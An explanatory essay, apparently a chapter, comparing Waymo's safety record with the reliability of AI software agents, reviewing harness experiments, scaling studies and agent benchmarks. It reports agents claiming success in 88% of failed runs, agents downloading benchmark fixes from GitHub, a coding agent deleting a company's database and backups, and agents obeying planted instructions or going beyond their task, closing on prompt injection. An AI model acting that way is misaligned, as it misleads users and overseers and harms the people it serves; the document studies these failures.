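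Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Jang cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars. Their newer age could explain part of that reduction, but it was still 90% compared with recent models that have modern driver assistance.

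The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends partly on the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo assumes that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rate also varies by city. Waymo's cars had similar injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles because the estimated human rate was much higher in San Francisco.

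Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can get hurt. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes had no one in them. People were hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened were also about 82% rarer.

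This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets Waymo serves. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The result also doesn't apply to Tesla. At the human injury rate in Waymo's areas, two million miles would produce only seven or eight injury crashes, too few to show anything but a very large difference.

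### What still goes wrong

Waymo's remaining failures are often in situations that most drivers would easily understand. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these incidents came after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The company issued a recall in December, which consisted of another software update. Earlier in 2025, it had recalled more than 1,200 cars because they could run into gates and chains across the road.

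Flooding was harder to fix. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio for five months after several of its cars got stuck on flooded roads there, according to UA.News. When every car runs the same version of the software, a weakness in it affects the whole fleet. A human driver might also misjudge the depth of the water, but that mistake would not take every other driver off the road.

None of these failures would change the crash statistics much. Passing a school bus usually harms nobody, and the cars don't crash while service is suspended. A company could therefore have an excellent safety record and still be unable to offer a service people can depend on in bad weather.

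### How far the analogy extends to software agents

Several differences suggest that software agents should need less time than self-driving cars did. Carmakers spent years teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes, whereas language models already have a lot of general knowledge. Patel suggested to Karpathy that putting an agent into a new job might therefore resemble taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because he thinks the models' general knowledge still has many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. Tesla has told some owners that the computers in their cars can't support unsupervised driving, a problem that a shop renting its refund agent over the internet won't have.

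The refund shop's mistakes also tend to be less harmful and easier to reverse than a car's, so it may need only two or three nines of reliability where a car needs many more. It can also gather evidence of reliability quickly. At 10,000 refunds a month, nine days without an error would show with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. Three months without an error would show the same for one in 10,000. But someone would have to check all 30,000 refunds from those three months, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

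Karpathy thinks software can be the harder problem in other ways. Driving is one task, while programmers do thousands of different ones, and some mistakes in code are as serious as a crash. In the same conversation, Patel observed that a person has a driving accident about once every seven years. An agent that made one disastrous mistake for every seven years' worth of human work would make it much sooner, because it works faster. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and backups took nine seconds, and an instant software update would not have restored the data.

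Agents also lack the measurements that showed progress in self-driving cars. Anyone can count miles, the law requires operators to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash. But most shops don't know how many refunds their employees get wrong. If one shop did measure this, its error rate would be a poor guide to the rate at a shop with a different refund policy, and the first shop would have to count again whenever it changed its policy.

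Narrowing the task may be the most transferable technique. Karpathy expects call centres to give AI about 80% of their volume and leave the rest to people who each supervise several AI systems. The refund agent's equivalent of a service area would be claims under $50 with a clear photograph and a single order. The shop can write that boundary into its payment software in an afternoon and widen it whenever the agent has performed well enough. Narrowing the task helps less with work such as running a software project, where an employer wants one worker who can deal with whatever comes up.

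## Experiments that change the engineering and keep the model

Waymo improved its models, sensors, maps and remote help over the same years, so its record doesn't show how much each contributed. Software agents are easier to test, because a researcher can give one model two different sets of tools or instructions and run both versions on the same tasks. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the engineering caused the difference.

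### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test may be harder to gain than ten more on a general knowledge test, so improvements on different tests are difficult to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures them in a common unit, based on how much more computing power in training would raise the score by the same amount. If a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C.

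One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model that researchers at Meta fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. Toolformer nevertheless did better than GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. On those questions, the compute-equivalent gain was therefore at least

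(3.1 × 10^23) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20.

The fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to the compute used for training. But the gain depended on the task. The gain was at least 7 on another set of questions, but Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds. The table gives an example of each.

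| Kind of technique | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off computing cost, as a share of training | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | From none to over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Harness | LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
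| Choosing among answers | A checking model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the estimated gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, but the improvements could make each answer much more expensive. Generating 100 answers and choosing the best is affordable in a demonstration, but a shop would pay for it on each of its 10,000 refunds a month. The estimates also leave out the engineers' time.

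A technique that improves a score only modestly can have a huge compute-equivalent gain if more computing power would barely have raised that score. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power raises a score by s points, and that a technique raises it by g points. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(g/s). A technique that adds ten points is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power if s is 10, but a 100,000-fold increase if s is 2. This could explain one of the survey's larger gains, over 220 for a web-browsing version of GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, because larger models often did worse on that test than small ones.

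The survey is also old. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of their figures come from papers that introduced a technique and tested it on models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. When they looked at chain-of-thought prompting on somewhat newer models, they found smaller gains. Recent studies mostly report score differences without converting them into computing power. For example, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared results for models in different harnesses and found tentative evidence that a harness designed for one benchmark can beat a general-purpose one.

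### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The largest gain in the survey came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI developed in 2022. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to requests, most of which came from its customers, and to rank its models' answers. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on both. Raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

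Davidson and colleagues put the gain at over 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests. This suggests that the fine-tuning mostly made the model do what people asked, without teaching it much about the world. Users could have gotten some of the benefit by writing better prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time, but only about 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

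The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was close to a natural experiment in interface design, because OpenAI put a chat window on technology that developers could already use.

But OpenAI changed more than the window. It had fine-tuned the model on conversations, so people could ask follow-up questions, and it made the service free. Enormous press coverage followed. Nobody knows how many of the 100 million users would have come if the same window had cost $20 a month, or if a free service had looked like the old page of expert settings. The number of users also doesn't measure dependability. ChatGPT still invented facts and references, which no redesign of the window could have prevented.

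### Interfaces for coding agents

Engineers can also redesign the interface the model uses. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues did this with SWE-agent, a harness for fixing bugs in real software projects. They thought a command line made for people might not suit a model, so they wrote simpler commands for viewing, searching and editing files. On a test of 300 bugs and other problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with these commands and 11% with only the standard Linux command line.

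Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Success fell to 15% when they removed a check that rejected edits with syntax errors, and to about 13% when the agent saw whole files instead of 100 lines at once. Adding a search tool that showed matches one by one made the agent worse, with 12% solved compared with 16% with no special search tool. The agent tended to page through every match, which filled its context.

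Two years later, much of the advantage of special commands seems to have disappeared. The SWE-agent project now offers a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, that gives the model only a command line. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared it with Claude Code and OpenCode, full products with special tools and much longer instructions. They ran seven models in all three harnesses on tasks from the same family as SWE-agent's. On the 45 hardest tasks, none of the harnesses led consistently, and their average scores were within 1.5 points of one another. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

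Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with Claude Code than with two other harnesses, even though Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) similarly found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses, tested with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, gave no longer time horizons than METR's simpler ones.

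The most useful part of Liu and Han's design was repeating runs with nothing changed. Swapping the harness typically changed the result on 13% of the hard tasks, from success to failure or the reverse, but rerunning the same harness also changed the result on 13%. Swapping the model changed it on 26%. Without the reruns, a reader might have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the harness.

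They also cut off the agents' internet access. In early runs with access, agents using two families of models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. A harness with better web access would have raised scores on this test without making the agents any better at fixing new bugs.

The choice of harness did affect results with some models. With one model from Alibaba's Qwen family, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by eight or nine points on the larger set, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A firm that chose its harness based on one model's results might therefore do better with a different harness after changing models.

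Other studies have found larger differences:

- *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a test of research and tool use, in which changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points.
- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models and found that one, Hermes Agent, had the highest average success rate with all three.
- *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that Anthropic's own harness trailed a neutral one by 9.0 points when Claude Opus 4.8 worked on existing software projects but led by 23.7 points on programming contest problems. There were only 19 contest problems, so the second figure is very uncertain.

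Some of these differences may reflect how well the researchers connected each harness to the test. Liu and Han point out that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A shop would gain from this kind of repair, because an agent with a faulty connection to the order database is useless, but the gain stops once the connection works. Liu and Han's own result applies to three mature products that already work, and with a single model, their 445-task test could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more.

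Harnesses differ more consistently in the resources they use. With the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, each task that Claude Code solved cost about three times as much as one that OpenCode solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times, while success rates differed by at most eight points. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two general-purpose agents that completed 31% and 25% of 100 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. In a smaller set of measured tasks, the first agent needed about 19 times as much memory as the second. The paper doesn't fully record which model settings each agent used, so it compares whole products, not harnesses alone.

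Lower costs can still make an agent more useful. At a third of the price, a shop could afford to run its refund agent twice on each case and send the case to an employee whenever the two answers differed.

### When the model runs out of room

Harness design matters more when a task produces more text than the model can take in at once. Lewis (2026) tested this in *Same Model, Different Harness* with two versions of one coding harness. The first added commands and results to the model's context until it was full, then stopped. The second shortened old results as space ran out and prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failing command.

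With a context of about 20,000 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also improved without any adjustment to the harness. When Lewis gave the original model a context of about 262,000 tokens, the two versions performed almost equally well, because the longer context gave the same benefit as the engineering.

Lewis designed the harness and had tried it on similar tasks during development, so the result may overstate how well it works. The control version was also crude, since an agent that stops when its context is full will fail many tasks it could finish with a slightly better harness.

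A large context doesn't help if the harness discards the wrong things. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores it by how few actions it needs compared with people. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the reasoning behind each move. The harness also drops the oldest moves when the record gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. The model also produced only about a sixth as much text.

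The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning and for summarising. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, well above its best score in the first.

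The harness was only part of the reason for Astra's score. With similar features, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard harness on the games that ARC Prize keeps private. Of the rise from there to Astra's 99.9%, the change of model accounts for about 55 points and the change of harness for another 37. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts of the launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so combined the effects of the two changes.

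The Astra result is also weaker evidence of what engineering can add for users than it appears. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding agent already use both features, so the standard harness had removed something OpenAI's customers already had. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare all companies' models under the same simple conditions, and it now publishes both kinds of score. For a shop choosing an agent, the more relevant score is the one from the harness it would use, though these games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike many refund requests.

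### Giving the agent the information it needs

A harness can keep a model's earlier work in its context, but someone still has to supply information such as the returns policy. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested how much this kind of context matters. In one condition, agents for healthcare and finance had vague instructions, little reference material, poorly described tools and few safeguards. In the other, all four were much better. Bousetouane ran three models from Meta's Llama family through 10,000 turns of simulated conversation and counted defects.

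| Model | Defects with poor context | Defects with good context | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (weak) | 98.4% | 52.1% | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (mid) | 49.8% | 0.5% | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (strong) | 49.0% | 0.8% | 48 |

In this study, good context reduced defects by about the same number of points for all three models, as the last column shows, so the effects of model strength and good context were mostly additive. The percentage reductions seem to support Cotra and Piper's premise that engineering is worth more on a stronger model, since good context eliminated nearly all defects for the mid and strong models but only about half for the weak one. But the weak model also started with far more defects, so a similar reduction in points was a smaller share of its total.

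A better model and better context could also replace each other to some extent. The weak model with good context produced about as many defects as the mid model with poor context, although the mid model has nearly nine times as many parameters. But going from mid to strong made no difference, and no model overcame the poor context. Perhaps about half the tests depended on information that the poor context left out, and on those even a perfect reasoner could only have guessed. *τ-bench* found something similar when it withheld the written policy from its airline agent.

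The percentages don't estimate how often such agents would fail at work, because Bousetouane's software set traps in every session to provoke failures such as unsafe actions, misuse of tools and invented facts. The software used language models, mainly a small one running locally, to judge whether the answers failed, and counted failures as defects. An agent with a 0.8% defect rate here might do better with ordinary customers, or worse if they brought problems that nobody had thought to test. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the testing software. The strongest model tested dates from April 2025, so a 2026 model might cope better with vague instructions.

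The poor context was also made poor on purpose, so a shop that had already given its agent a clear policy and well-described tools would gain much less than 48 points from further work. Because everything improved at once, the results don't show whether the safeguards, the reference material or the tool descriptions caused the gain.

Two studies that removed parts of a harness one at a time suggest that knowledge about the task matters most. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a harness that improves itself by storing skills and scripts from earlier tasks. It raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the stored skills from the improved harness lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing the scripts by 3.7, and removing the improved prompts by 1.5. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested two small models. For the smaller one, the largest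 losses came from removing custom tools and a file of lessons from earlier runs. Most of the rules that forced the models to check or stop made no measurable difference, but without a final check, the smaller model delivered a result on 73% of held-out tasks instead of 88%.

This may explain why Liu and Han found so little difference between their three harnesses. On spreadsheet editing, for instance, the success rates were within two points of one another. All three were general-purpose products, and none contained lessons about the particular tasks. A shop would probably gain more from writing down how it handles damaged goods than from replacing one such product with another.

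However, stored lessons can make a test too easy. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, an automatically improved harness did better with all three models, but the researchers scored it on the same tasks that had provided feedback for the improvements.

### What better models make unnecessary

Sutton's lesson seems to apply to the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses. The history of SWE-agent supports this, and *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports it more directly. According to Liu and Han, it found that capable models did as well with only a command line as with special tools, at lower cost. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that parts that divide the work or manage the context may last longer, because any task longer than the model's context needs some kind of harness.

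Better models can also compensate for faulty engineering. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, examined 575 packages of instructions and scripts for agents and found that about two-thirds contained contradictions, such as instructions that promised something the script didn't do. They repaired one such fault in each of 49 tasks, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by only 0.023. Both models nearly always read the faulty instructions, but Haiku failed by following them in 30% of runs and DeepSeek in 12%. The models come from different companies, so this isn't a clean test of scale. Still, it suggests that careful instructions help more when a model is less able to notice mistakes in them.

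Engineering can also stop helping when the model stays the same. Liu and Han cite a study that tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness with the same model. Success rates didn't improve significantly, but the model processed nearly twice as much text by the last release. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and other records and likewise found that improving one part of an agent often doesn't lead to more completed tasks. For example, finding the right file more often doesn't help the user if the agent still writes the wrong fix.

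*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that developers can also build engineering into the next model by training it on records of an agent working in a good harness. The model may then need less help, but it can also become dependent on that harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. In such cases, scale and engineering are hard to separate even in an experiment that keeps the model fixed, because training has already adapted the model to one of the harnesses.

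Developers can find out which parts of their harness still help by removing them one at a time whenever they change models. Liu and Han did this with Claude Code, removing its file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45 hard ones, changed by at most one. A developer might reasonably drop either part to save money, but it would be safer to repeat the test on more tasks first, because a set of 45 would probably miss a loss of several percentage points.

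## What newer and larger models have fixed, and what they have not

Researchers can also do the reverse and put a newer or larger model into the same harness. A newer model was usually trained with more computing power, but also with better data and more fine-tuning, so most of these comparisons measure overall progress in models rather than the effect of size.

### Reliability over two years

The most detailed comparison is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study that separates reliability from accuracy. It covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, opening files and combining what it finds. The second was the airline version of τ-bench.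 The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an audit had found errors in the rest.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and tool names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, the researchers use

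outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Suppose two agents each get 60% of refunds right. One always succeeds on the same 60 out of 100 kinds of refund and always fails on the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other succeeds in three out of five runs on every kind, so it scores 0.04. Only the first agent could safely handle some kinds of refund alone.

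Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of all 15 agents.

| Measure (1 is best) | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range across all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Average confidence matches average success | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| More confident when right than when wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
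| Copes with failing tools | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Copes with changed formats | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Copes with reworded instructions | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The most accurate agent solved almost five times as many tasks as the least accurate but was barely more consistent. The least accurate agent probably scored high on consistency because it failed the same tasks every time. The least consistent agent, which scored 0.55, was right about half the time. The best agents still vary a good deal. A task with mixed results, solved on some runs and failed on others, scores at most 0.36, so a consistency score of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results.

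Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they know more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models could also be consistent partly because they fail the same tasks every time. The researchers suspect that consistent failure helps explain why some models became more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. Users notice this variation. In 2024, ten journalists asked New York City's government chatbot the same question and got different wrong answers, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

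#### Knowing when it will fail

Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to how often they succeed. If a well-calibrated refund agent is 80% confident about each of 100 refunds, about 80 of them are right. Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy alone, since an agent that always claims to be 90% sure becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 90%.

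The shop can't tell from calibration alone which refunds to check. If the agent is 80% confident about every refund, its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help find the 20 mistakes. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by declining the tasks they were least sure of, but newer models were not noticeably better at this, and a few were worse.

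So the shop's plan to send only doubtful cases to staff still works poorly if the agent has to judge which cases are doubtful. A separate program trained to predict the agent's failures might do better. The researchers relied on the agents' own ratings because training such a program requires examples of past successes and failures, and customers of the large AI companies usually can't see inside the models.

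#### Faults, wording and rules

Failing tools and changed formats hardly affected most agents, though the researchers tested only a few of the changes that real software goes through. Rewording the requests did more harm, mainly on GAIA. An airline's system allows only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request may still take the right steps, but on the open web the same misreading can start a different search. The refund shop is more like the airline, so rewording would probably do less harm there.

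Recent models also broke fewer rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. The most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged what counted as a violation, so its mistakes affect these scores.

#### How much the study shows

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the overall reliability of AI agents has improved only slightly in two years. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. But the overall score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness had little room to rise, since even the least robust agent scored 0.84. Predictability improved a lot, with the most accurate agent scoring almost twice as high as the least accurate, while consistency barely changed.

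The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. The airline set has just 26 tasks, so one task changes accuracy by almost four points. The researchers also corrected two problems before final publication. Their original formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, and some agents had been finding GAIA's answers online. The main conclusion did not change after either correction.

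Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability won't necessarily take care of itself as agents become more accurate. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but below 100% accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues are right, but a shop can tolerate even unpredictable mistakes if they are rare enough and cost little enough.

### People working with newer models

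An unpredictable model can still help someone who checks its work, so another measure of progress is how much time newer models save people. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two randomised trials on this. In one, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades. The gains were four times larger for the less skilled translators.

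In a second paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The tasks, such as revising a report, analysing a test or making slides, took 26 minutes on average. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of seven, and a grade of five or more doubled the worker's pay.

Having access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. Each further year of progress in models cut the time for a task by about 8%. A tenfold increase in computing power cut it by about 6%, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. If the estimate is right, halving the time through computing power alone would take almost 11 tenfold increases, compared with about four between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025.

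Progress was slower on tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The time people took on these tasks fell by 4.8% a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement, compared with 10.7% a year on analysis and writing. But the models could only exchange text with the worker, and Merali warns in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a post about the trial, that this probably understates what current AI can do on such tasks. The trial also ran between May and July 2025, according to Merali's registration, before agents that operate software had become common. The result therefore shows that better advice doesn't help much when a person still has to operate the software.

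More surprisingly, people using larger models did not produce better work on the analysis and writing tasks. Without a person, the models' scores rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best averaged more than six out of seven. People working alone averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse.

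This is a deployment gap that widened as the models improved. The workers' average grade was below the one that earned the bonus, so they weren't simply stopping once they had earned it. Perhaps they couldn't tell when a draft was better than anything they would have written. An employer could tell staff to edit less, but this is only safe if the model's bad drafts are rare or easy to spot. Merali didn't make the same comparison for the tasks that involved tools.

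### Operating a computer

Newer models can click through software themselves. OSWorld, a 2024 test of this ability, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). When it came out, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% on a corrected version. Albayaydh and colleagues report that the success rate on WebArena, a test of using websites, rose from about 14% to 62% in a year and a half. Much of the interface problem has therefore disappeared without anyone redesigning the software for AI.

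But a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these tasks with 108 longer ones, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must read the company's guide, find receipts in email and charges in a bank account, fill in an old web form, notice a new email that changes the claim, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A program checks an average of about 27 points per task, so the researchers can report how often the agent finishes and how far it gets.

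| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | About $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | About $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | About $26 |

GPT-5.5 got as much partial credit as Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Which measure matters depends on the work. Half of a draft report may save its author an hour, but the finance department will return an expense claim with the wrong total. If the refund agent pays the customer but doesn't correct her address, it has done most of the job, but her other order will still go to the wrong house.

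Counting only fully completed tasks also raises the cost. At $72 an attempt and one success in five, each completed task costs about $350, excluding the cost of having a person check which attempts succeeded. For the median task, that is more than $200 for each hour a person would take to do the work.

Longer tasks were much harder. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison by length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could operate the programs well enough, but they failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Albayaydh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models also tended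 to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

The paper concludes that progress depends less on larger models or longer budgets than on memory, self-correction and the ability to follow a changing screen. Its results don't rule out that models will gain these abilities through ordinary progress. When each agent could take only one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks and its immediate predecessor completed 13.9%. The test came out before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its scores may already be out of date.

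The earlier progress was real despite the low scores. Agents learned to use ordinary software, and a firm with many two-minute tasks can benefit from that now. The new test measures whether agents can complete a whole job, which they would have to do to replace a person.

### Surroundings that don't cooperate

In most tests, nearly everything the agent encounters is relevant to its task. A real mailbox also contains other people's requests, and a real payment system sometimes fails halfway through a payment. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured how such surroundings affect an agent's success. They took 618 tasks from a set of nine simulated apps, including email and payments, and added up to four kinds of trouble to each. They tested 16 models on the original tasks, on the tasks with each kind of trouble alone, and on the tasks with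 all of them together.

| Trouble | Example for the refund shop | Average share of successes lost | Loss in stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's instruction | The customer's brother asks for the money to go to his card | 42% | Larger |
| Unclear error | The payment tool fails without saying whether the money went out | 22% | Smaller |
| Invitation to go beyond the task | A note suggests changing something in another app | 19% | Larger |
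| Planted instruction | Text in a record tells whoever reads it to do something unrelated | 10% | No clear trend |

With all the problems combined, average success fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Lia and Dipta report that the strongest models lost the most, which is true in percentage points. The five best fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, almost twice the drop of the five weakest. But the weakest started from only 44%, so they lost 56% of their successes, while the strongest lost half. Greater ability on the clean tasks gave little protection, but it didn't make agents lose a larger share of their successes. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the rest, falling from 90.8% to 72.5%.

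The strongest models also became less consistent. Lia and Dipta ran 13 of the models four times on each task and compared the share of tasks each model solved at least once with the share it solved every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew from 9 points on clean tasks to 27 on troubled ones. For the weakest models it shrank, because they failed more tasks on every try. Retrying did not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks on a single try but only 44% of the troubled ones in four tries.

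Users often would not have known that anything had gone wrong. In failed runs with all the problems present, the agents claimed success 88% of the time on average. For example, an agent would tell a customer that her refund was on its way when it had gone to her brother.

These figures show how agents can fail, not how often they would fail in ordinary use. Lia and Dipta designed the four kinds of trouble themselves, and few real tasks would contain all of them at once. A person might also follow a plausible message from a relative, but the study did not compare the agents with people.

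### Hostile input

Attackers make reliability harder to achieve because they can choose the inputs most likely to make a model fail and keep trying. The main threat to agents is prompt injection, or instructions planted in material that the model reads. If an agent resists 97% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

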